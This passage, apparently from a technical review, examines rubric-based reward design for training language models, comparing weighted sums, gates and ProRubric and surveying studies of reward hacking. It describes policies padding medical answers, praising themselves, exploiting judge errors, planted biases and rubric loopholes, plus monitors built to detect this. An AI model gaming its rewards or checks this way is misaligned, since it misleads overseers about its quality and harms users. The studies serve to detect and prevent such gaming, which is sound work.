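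Explicit aggregation was also more sensitive to which model wrote the rubric. Switching from o3-mini's rubrics to GPT-4o's raised the HealthBench score by 0.042 with explicit aggregation, but by only 0.009 with implicit aggregation. This may be because a judge that reads the whole list can discount a badly chosen criterion, while a formula always counts it at its stated weight.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that the judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. That may be right, but the two methods also differ in how the judge scores. The fixed-weight method adds up yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, while in the other method the judge gives one graded rating after reading all the criteria. A weighted sum of graded scores might have done better than the sum they tested.

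### What the merged rating hides

The implicit judge outputs only a single rating, such as 7. For the succulent question, the rubric might require the answer to name a fungus, recommend isolating the plant and explain how to water it. If the bacterial answer got a 6, an engineer could read these criteria in the log but couldn't tell which ones the answer had failed.

In a separate test of implicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues removed the weights from the rubrics, and the HealthBench score barely changed, from 0.372 with weights to 0.376 without. An engineer who gives truth a higher weight in the judge's prompt therefore can't assume that the rating will reflect that weight.

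Explicit weights can mislead too, because a judge separates good answers from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues found that the sum of one judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when this unevenness favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. But an engineer with some labelled answers can find such errors by inspecting the separate scores, which a merged rating doesn't provide.

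Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit sum is more transparent and gives more control. They did the work at Scale AI, which advertises the method as a more interpretable approach to training but, in its summary, favours the variant that hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

In RedNote's experiment, the weighted sum improved the policy less than the gate did, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it seriously harmed the policy. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical questions, using rubrics of around 30 criteria and a weighted sum of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the same kind of rubric that the policy trained on. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by practising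 doctors and never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

For the model with 4 billion parameters, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the emergency referral in verbose text.

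The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both measures, so the appropriateness scores depend on how a model applied the doctors' criteria. It agreed with individual doctors slightly less than the doctors agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65 on a metric that balances false positives and false negatives). Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a clear decision.

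### Equal pay for unequal effort

The researchers trace the damage to the incentives in a weighted sum. If p_i is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and w_i is that criterion's weight, the expected reward for a rubric with positive weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion has a fixed weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care takes medical reasoning that a small model may not have, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If the two have the same weight, adding reminders is the easier way to raise the reward.

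ProRubric, the researchers' alternative, sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions, and a dimension earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With q_i equal to 1 if the answer satisfies criterion i and 0 otherwise, and W_k the total weight of dimension k, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a dimension has one hard criterion, which the policy meets 20% of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 50% of the time each. Under an equally weighted sum, meeting any one criterion 40 percentage points more often adds 0.13 to the dimension's expected score. If all three must be met and the outcomes are independent, the same improvement adds 0.04 for an easy criterion and 0.10 for the hard one.

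A language model sorts the criteria into dimensions once, before training. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it grouped 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognising the emergency, listing possible causes, describing the tests to expect and communicating clearly. It also rewrote each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which lists faults that void the whole dimension. The judge reads these paragraphs and gives one verdict for each.

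This reduces the log from 32 verdicts to four. An answer fails the emergency dimension if it doesn't recommend urgent care or if it omits the instruction not to eat or drink, so an engineer can't tell from a 0 which of these very different faults occurred.

### Finding the incentive before training

Developers can also look for a bad incentive without training a policy. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how each reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column shows the effect of grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses.

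| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the most important advice lowered it. A policy could therefore drop that advice, add a medical term and still score higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming, and ProRubric's rewritten dimensions penalised the needless test.

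But deleting the key recommendation lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points, which is very little for a reward meant to protect it. One reason may be that many of the untrained model's answers had already scored 0 on the relevant dimension, so the deletion could not lower that score further.

### Testing other explanations

Longer answers, a biased judge or unsuitable training data might also explain the fall in appropriateness. The next table compares policies whose reward or training was changed in different ways. Each trained policy's result is an average over three runs of the smaller model.

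| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating by the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
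| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model. A strong one restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much at all. (The two rows use coefficients of 0.01 and 0.04.)

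Appropriateness scores fell whichever judge was used, but the size of the fall depended on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna, which comes from a different model family than the training judge, gave the untrained model 33.7, the weighted-sum policy 14.4 and ProRubric 20.3. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a much smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8. A judge close to the training reward may therefore understate the harm that training does, which is a reason for caution about RedNote's self-graded table.

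To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers released with the same rubric collection, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so answers can score well on a rubric and still be good. Imitation also matched ProRubric on coverage, making it the better choice in medicine on these measures. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 12 percentage points, while the weighted sum and ProRubric each raised it by about seven.

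### A partial recovery

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. Its answers still averaged 9,800 characters because the dimension scores are added together. A policy can't offset a missed criterion within a dimension, but it can still earn credit by adding material for another dimension.

The strict all-or-nothing rule seems to matter less than one might expect. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit on a four-level scale reached 36.3, and a version in which the judge gave one overall rating reached 36.7. None of these methods gives a separate reward for each criterion. The overall-rating result also supports the finding by Gunjal and colleagues, with a different policy and judge.

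Besides the formula, some of the damage came from what the rubric left out. When the researchers added one criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria achieved. They don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the doctors' criteria check. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1, still below the untrained model.

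### From clinical advice to search

RedNote's results and the medical ones may conflict less than they seem to. RedNote's table lists scores on the dimensions that the policies trained on. These scores correspond to coverage, which also rose under the weighted sum in medicine, so a similar table for the medical policy would have looked like a success. RedNote's expert comparison is closer to a test of appropriateness, but it measures only overall preference.

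A collapse as large as the one in medicine still seems unlikely in RedNote's search. Its reward has a length rule and separate scores for repetition, off-topic content and putting the main point early, so padding lowers the reward even under a weighted sum. The usability score, which covers the last three, rose from 0.794 to 0.860 in the weighted-sum run. The rubrics in the medical experiment did not consistently penalise unrequested material. But RedNote also rewards a rich variety of claims, which could encourage a milder version of the same behaviour.

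The effect also varied with the type of task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training on the weighted sum lowered scores on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions where broad coverage is the goal, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

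Search includes both kinds of task. The succulent question resembles a medical one, because the advice depends on one fact and extra tips can't make up for getting it wrong. A request for things to see around Changbai Mountain is closer to a ResearchQA question, since a longer list may be more useful. A single formula for all queries could be too lenient for the succulent question and too strict for the Changbai request.

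Experiments with search agents give some direct support for conditional rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) rewards an agent for good search queries and good summaries of the results. The agent was more accurate when these rewards depended on a correct final answer than when it always received them. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), replacing a correctness gate with a linear sum also made training worse. But a gate with a constant weight did the worst of the changes to the reward's structure, including the linear sum, so a gate alone wasn't enough.

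Results from other tasks are similarly mixed. For a smart-home assistant, *Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that accuracy fell 4.62% when a sum replaced a reward in which one failed dimension vetoed the rest. *FACES* (2026) compared formulas on existing emotional-support replies, without training a model with each formula. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top-ranked quarter of replies under an equal-weight mean and none under a gate or a geometric mean. However, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that hard thresholds for a length reward produced worse and overly short answers, while a smooth multiplier maintained quality. RedNote's gate is also smooth, which may have helped its training.

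The search agents had an advantage over RedNote because their gates checked the final answer against a known correct one. RedNote's gate depends mostly on judges, which can miss a false claim.

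## Training experiments in which models game the judged criteria

The weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* encouraged padding because easy criteria added as much reward as hard ones. A policy can also gain reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes. A score vector might make such hacking harder, because an answer has to do well on several criteria at once, or it might at least show an engineer where the hacking occurs.

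### Why several scores might be harder to game

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using several scores makes reward hacking harder. If the reward includes separate ratings for helpfulness and verbosity, an answer that seems more helpful because it rambles gains on helpfulness but loses on verbosity.

The researchers trained a small policy, Gemma 2B, on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A larger reward model, trained on a big collection of human preferences, served as an outside measure of quality. They optimised answers with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 405 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Two earlier defences against reward hacking each failed under one of these methods, with the outside score falling as optimisation continued.

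Averaging the scores of an ordinary preference model and a separate attribute model worked better than both defences. But in best-of-n sampling, the combination did worse than a preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Zhang and colleagues then trained both kinds of score on one shared language model, and the outside score kept rising under both methods. Joint training also improved the attribute scores. On RewardBench, the average of the attribute scores picked the better answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% when they were trained alone.

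This is good evidence for training a reward model on several attributes, but weaker evidence for using the vector of attribute scores as the reward. The jointly trained model's single preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with its attribute scores. Training on the attribute ratings had apparently improved what the shared model learned, so a developer could discard the vector after training.

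Zhang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound that holds under certain assumptions:

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

Here r_s is the single preference score, r_m is the average of the predicted attribute scores, and c and ε are constants. A high preference score therefore sets a minimum for this average. One attribute can still score very low if the others score high, and the bound applies to predicted scores, which may be wrong.

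### When the judge credits criteria that an answer fails

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on written criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers on the same criteria, but their grades were not used in the reward. Any difference between their grades and the training judge's must therefore come from the judges.

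Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They measured what share of this new credit all three panel judges rejected:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

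| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credit rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

As the judge, GPT-4o mini got about one in six verdicts wrong on the untrained model's medical answers. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the credit it newly gave was wrong. This share also rose by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Testing a judge on existing answers can therefore make it look much safer than it will be in training.

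The weak judge's errors also affected performance on an outside test, HealthBench. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.316 by the end of training.

A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with strong judges as well as weak ones.

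### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, all from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubric.

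| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These ratings form a score vector that clearly shows the damage. The training rubrics also had separate criteria, but 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness checks and things to avoid. It's easier to list facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

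The instructions for the second comparison may have exaggerated the gap, because they told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Each training setup was also run only once. But all three judges rated the trained model lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

Some generated rubrics contain mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't provide one. Under a rubric written by a model, an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect, while the honest answer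 scored 36.

To measure how common such defects are, Qin and colleagues had a strong model read each rubric and write an answer that would score as high as possible. They counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims ruled out by a separate list of allowed and forbidden claims. Across eleven rubric-writing models, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited on 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, 36% to 98% were exploited, but none of the 45 rubrics written to match the lists of allowed claims were.

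Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 67% to 49% for one model and from 36% to 22% for another. The absolute figures are uncertain, because changing the model that checked for forbidden claims moved the rate from 33% to 76% with the same rubrics, answers and scores. The test also used an attacker that could read the rubric, while a policy in training usually receives only the resulting reward.

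Such a defect would matter in a system like RedNote's, which has a dimension for refusing when evidence is missing. If that dimension defines a good refusal wrongly, better judges will only apply the wrong definition more consistently.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell how much of a judge's score reflects real quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score as a sum:

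$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is true quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. Reward hacking means that B rises on average while true quality stays level or falls. Because a judge has many overlapping biases and true quality can't be observed directly, nobody can tell from a rise in J which term caused it.

The researchers therefore deliberately added a bias to the reward. A second judge checked for one chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found that feature. They used the ordinary judge's score as a proxy for true quality. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, testing four biases on each. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or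 fell.

The policy exploited some biases much sooner than others. In the health runs, it began exploiting a favoured tone at step 68 and self-praise only at step 460. During the first 60 steps, the tone was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. Training picks up a feature more easily when it isn't associated with worse answers, and an engineer is probably less likely to recognise such a feature as a fault.

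Training with the self-praise bias lowered the health model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. In the instruction-following run, the harm did not show up on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator favored some of the same features as the biased reward.

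### Why a shared bias leaves no trace in the profile

The same formula can be extended to a vector. Suppose one model judges every dimension, and some feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, raises all of its scores by the same amount b. If q_k is the answer's true quality on dimension k, its score is

$$s_k = q_k + b + \epsilon_k$$

An engineer who wants to find an answer's weak point looks at its profile, meaning how each score compares with the average of all the scores. Subtracting that average gives

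$$s_k - \bar s = (q_k - \bar q) + (\epsilon_k - \bar\epsilon)$$

The bias b cancels out of the differences between scores. If the bacterial answer deserves 0.2 for grounding, 0.7 for clarity and 0.6 for coverage, a bias of 0.2 raises these to 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Grounding is still the lowest by the same margin, so the log looks like that of a better answer with the same weakness. Adding more dimensions doesn't help, because averaging tends to reduce the random errors but leaves b unchanged.

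If only some of the answers in a GRPO group have the confident tone, training favours them.

A real bias is unlikely to raise the scores on every dimension equally. One that raised clarity scores more than grounding scores would change the profile, but so would a real improvement in clarity. Judges also mix dimensions, as the editing experiments showed. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an LLM's score for one quality of a summary can track the true scores for other qualities more closely than the true scores for that quality.

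Using several judge models helps only if their biases differ. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. When set to be strict, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Four of the judges came from different labs, but when one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

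Models trained on a majority vote of five judges still refused to name at least 85% of the former-state capitals they had known before. Neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed this loss. A panel with a shared bias would reward a policy that gamed the judges, although these models weren't doing so.

### Changing the criteria during training

If a policy exploits a criterion because it pays at every step, one remedy is to make the payment unreliable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step:

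$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here m_k is 1 if criterion k counts at this step and 0 otherwise. The same criteria count for every answer in a GRPO group, so the rewards remain comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded test answers. Without dropout, the medical policy's score from the held-out judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows the held-out judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

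| Criteria left out | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, steps 400–600 | Science, fall from peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it hardly changed the best score reached during training. A developer who stopped each run at its peak would gain little from dropout. But finding that peak requires a held-out judge, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't use one.

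Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out at only 25% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no remedy, at 27.0% in medicine.

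Dropout can't remove a bias that raises every score, because the remaining criteria still have it. It would also weaken RedNote's constraints, since a false claim would go unpenalized whenever the hallucination scores were left out. Tracing the reward would require logging which criteria counted at each step.

CARE repairs the criteria instead. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compare the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. A judge decides whether the policy's answer meets the criteria in substance or exploits a loophole. One user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, for example, but the rubric asked only for a script, and the policy wrote computer code. When the judge finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto criterion that forbids the behaviour. The reward becomes

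$$R = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right)\prod_{v \in V} s_v$$

where V is the set of veto criteria. All scores are 0 or 1, so breaking a single veto criterion makes the whole reward 0. If there is no loophole, the judge adds or sharpens a criterion based on the most important difference between the two answers.

With ordinary rubric training, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined, while with CARE it rose over all 300 steps and reached 47%. In a version that only repaired loopholes, replacing the veto with a weighted average lowered the score on InfoBench, an instruction-following test, from 82.9 to 80.8.

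Removing the reference answers had a larger effect, lowering the score to 77.4, below the 81.2 of ordinary rubric training. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when the judge had a reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. With a veto, one wrong criterion can cancel the reward for a good answer.

CARE leaves a written record of the loopholes it found, which is easier to interpret than a falling score. But the criteria keep changing, so an engineer can't directly compare this week's training reward with last week's. CARE also needs a reliable reference answer for every prompt, which would be expensive for a search engine whose evidence changes daily. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs rubrics before training starts, which would keep the criteria fixed during the run.

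### Rule-based checks as an anchor

Code that tests a fact about an answer isn't swayed by the answer's tone, so a rule-based check can anchor part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes such a check but gives it only a tenth of the weight. In the first experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy also praised its own answers, but the fix relied on the judge instead of code. Two criteria were added to the all-or-nothing reward, under which the judge looked for signs of reward hacking. These criteria and a judge trained for the task together ended the problem.

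When a rule blocks a known exploit, the policy may find another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, in four runs with policies primed to produce several exploits. Each time a rule blocked one exploit, the policy switched to a different one, which a forecast made before training had correctly named in three of the runs.

Rule-based anchors also cover only what code can measure. A biased judge can't affect RedNote's format and length rules, but those rules don't catch false claims that the judge accepts.

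### Which hacks the vector could have revealed

Padding is the easiest hack to detect. In the medical run with the strong judge, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which a length check would catch. RedNote's scores for repetition and off-topic content might also have fallen. Sorting the rubric's verdicts by type would have revealed another sign of gaming. The share of criteria met rose by 34.9 percentage points for safety disclaimers but fell by 6.3 points for criteria that forbid something. This imbalance wasn't visible in the total score, which rose by 13.5 points.

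The same breakdown would have misled a reader about factual correctness. The share of correctness criteria met rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, but the panel's separate rating of factual correctness fell by 0.85 points.

A training judge's own errors are harder to detect from its scores. At step 600 of the dropout experiment, the share of criteria passed by the training judge, GPT-4o mini, differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with and without dropout. The held-out judge's pass rate was up to 7.3 points higher with dropout. An engineer who saw only the training judge's verdicts would have thought the policies were about equally good.

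One warning sign of gaming can be measured without a held-out judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing midway through the runs with the weak judge. It can help researchers decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the faulty criterion.

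Reading the answers can also reveal hacking. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that compares early and late answers in a training log. The agent could see the rubric and the total score, but not the planted bias. Its best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the step where hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, whether or not they saw the score. Each run had only one planted bias, so mixtures of biases that arise naturally may be harder to find.

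The ivermectin rubric would have passed all of these checks on the scores, since the judge applied it as written. A person could have caught the mistake before training by comparing the criterion with the documents. Written criteria have this advantage over a single learned score only if someone reads them.

A held-out judge can also miss a bias if it shares the training judge's preferences. Yue and Vance could detect the refused capitals because they had the correct answers. For open-ended questions without an answer key, people must check the facts themselves to find such a bias.

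## Evidence from live use

In 2026, RedNote ran an A/B test of SearchLLM to see how searchers themselves responded, since the people who rate answers for a study are rarely the ones who asked the questions. Some users got answers from SearchLLM, and others got answers from the model it was meant to replace.

### What RedNote measured

RedNote used a hash function to turn each user's ID into a number, which determined the user's group. The assignment was effectively random, and each user stayed in the same group. Each group received 10% of live traffic over the same period, so a holiday or a news event would have affected all of them alike. The table gives the four metrics Wu and colleagues report.

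| Metric | Definition | Result for SearchLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consumption rate | Share of sessions in which the user stays on the answer for more than 5 seconds | Up 1.03% |
| Skip rate | Share of sessions in which the user scrolls past the answer in under 1.5 seconds | Fell |
| Re-search rate | How often the user rewords the query right after seeing the answer | Down 2.81% |
| Bad-case rate | Share of answers with a severe fault, such as a safety risk or an obvious hallucination | Stayed "at a minimal level" |

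The first three metrics come from users' behaviour. For the fourth, people audit a sample of the logs every day.

The percentages are relative changes, and Wu and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 60% of sessions had counted as valid consumption before, a 1.03% increase would bring that to 60.6%, or about six more sessions per thousand. The effect is small but probably real, since the changes are statistically significant. Small gains may be normal for established products. *E-GenRM* (2026) reports that a Taobao shopping agent trained with a specialised judge model raised its "effective assistance rate" by 1.39 percentage points over 14 days.

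None of the three behavioural metrics measures truth. A user who is wrongly told that bacteria cause anthracnose may spend 20 seconds on the answer, buy the antibiotic and never reword the query. All three metrics would count that session as a success. A single sentence can answer the question about which gate to use for Baixi, but if the user reads it in three seconds and leaves, the session doesn't count as valid consumption. That metric could therefore work against Answer Firstness, RedNote's own score for putting the main point early.

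The re-search rate is a better sign of usefulness than time on page, because padding might keep people on the page longer but shouldn't stop them from searching again if they haven't found their answer. Both metrics improved, so longer answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a confident false answer can also improve both.

The bad-case rate is therefore the only metric directly related to whether answers are true. It stayed low but may not have fallen, and an auditor looking for obvious hallucinations might well accept the claim about bacteria. The audited rates for both groups would show whether training reduced severe errors in live answers.

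RedNote also left a few subject areas out of the training set to see whether the improvement would carry over to them. Wu and colleagues write that SearchLLM remained safe and kept its quality in those areas, but they don't name the areas or give separate figures in their discussion.

### What the test can credit, and what training cost

The test compared SearchLLM with its own starting point, a model RedNote had trained by supervised learning on examples of good answers. It therefore measures the combined effect of everything RedNote added afterwards: GRPO, the judges, the two rules, the gate, and half a million search contexts that included queries users had complained about. It can't show how much each contributed. Training on the same queries with a single-number reward might have produced much of the gain.

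RedNote could have tested this, because it had already trained one policy on GenRM's scores and another on the weighted sum for its offline comparison. Giving each policy a tenth of the traffic would have shown whether users noticed the difference.

Training with this reward system takes a lot of compute. RedNote ran it on 16 of the 18 GPU nodes, leaving two for the policy. SearchLLM doesn't need the judges to answer users, so the compute they use doesn't grow with the number of searches, but RedNote has to run them again whenever it retrains the model this way. Faster scoring heads like ProbeRM's could reduce the compute needed.

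### A support agent whose answers experts checked

The most informative live test of a similar reward comes from customer support. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe an agent built by T-Tech that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. Its training reward is

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,p\,q\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\, w_{\text{traj}}$$

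Here p is a judge's score for how well the agent's retrieved evidence supports its claims. The coverage score c reflects how much of a human operator's answer the agent reproduced, counting only claims that the agent could have verified. This score is usually capped if the agent misses what the customer wanted. The value q is the share of the relevant document sections that the agent looked up. The factor w_rule lowers the reward when the agent breaks support rules, and an LLM judge detects these violations with help from coded privacy checks. Code computes w_traj, which penalises overlong or malformed output.

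An answer with no support for its claims scores zero, however complete it is, because p multiplies both terms in the brackets. Breaking a support rule reduces the score less, because w_rule never falls below 0.4.

T-Tech tested five assistants on 19,118 customers over nine days. Experts then reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three assistants that T-Tech had trained, without knowing which assistant had written the answers.

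| Assistant | Conversations closed without a human operator | Operator time per customer | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot with a fixed dialogue tree | 63.3% | Baseline | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not reported |
| Model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO with a style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO with the reward above | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

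The imitation model and the final GRPO model differed by only about two percentage points in the share of conversations they closed. But the imitation model made more than three times as many critical errors, and 5.0% of its answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 0.6% for the GRPO model. Tracking only customer behaviour would have missed most of this difference, and RedNote's three behavioural metrics have the same weakness.

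The style reward shows that a judge calibrated on human choices can still favour a model that does worse with customers. The reward favoured answers that followed the structure and tone of a good operator's reply. In offline comparisons, the judge preferred answers from the model trained with this reward to the final model's in 74.2% of non-tied votes. But with real customers, it closed fewer conversations than either of T-Tech's other models. The judge may have measured style well, but style poorly predicted whether customers still needed an operator. The two GRPO rewards also differed in how they scored coverage and penalised broken rules, so style may not account for the whole gap.

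T-Tech then compared the final model with the old bot in about 35,000 conversations. The share closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Some of those customers may have given up, so T-Tech also measured the share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent (4.38 against 4.45), but the difference was not statistically significant. This test compared two complete systems with different documents and tools, so it is weaker evidence about the reward than the five-way trial.

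Experts kept checking the agent's work after launch. They found an error of some kind in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, compared with 9.3% in the test, although the two samples may not be comparable.

### A weighted sum in ByteDance's customer service

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a ByteDance customer-service model whose final training reward is a weighted sum of nine scores. Code checks format, length and prohibited terms. Judges score dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool use, adherence to a rubric written for the particular request, business risk (such as promising what the company can't guarantee) and hallucination.

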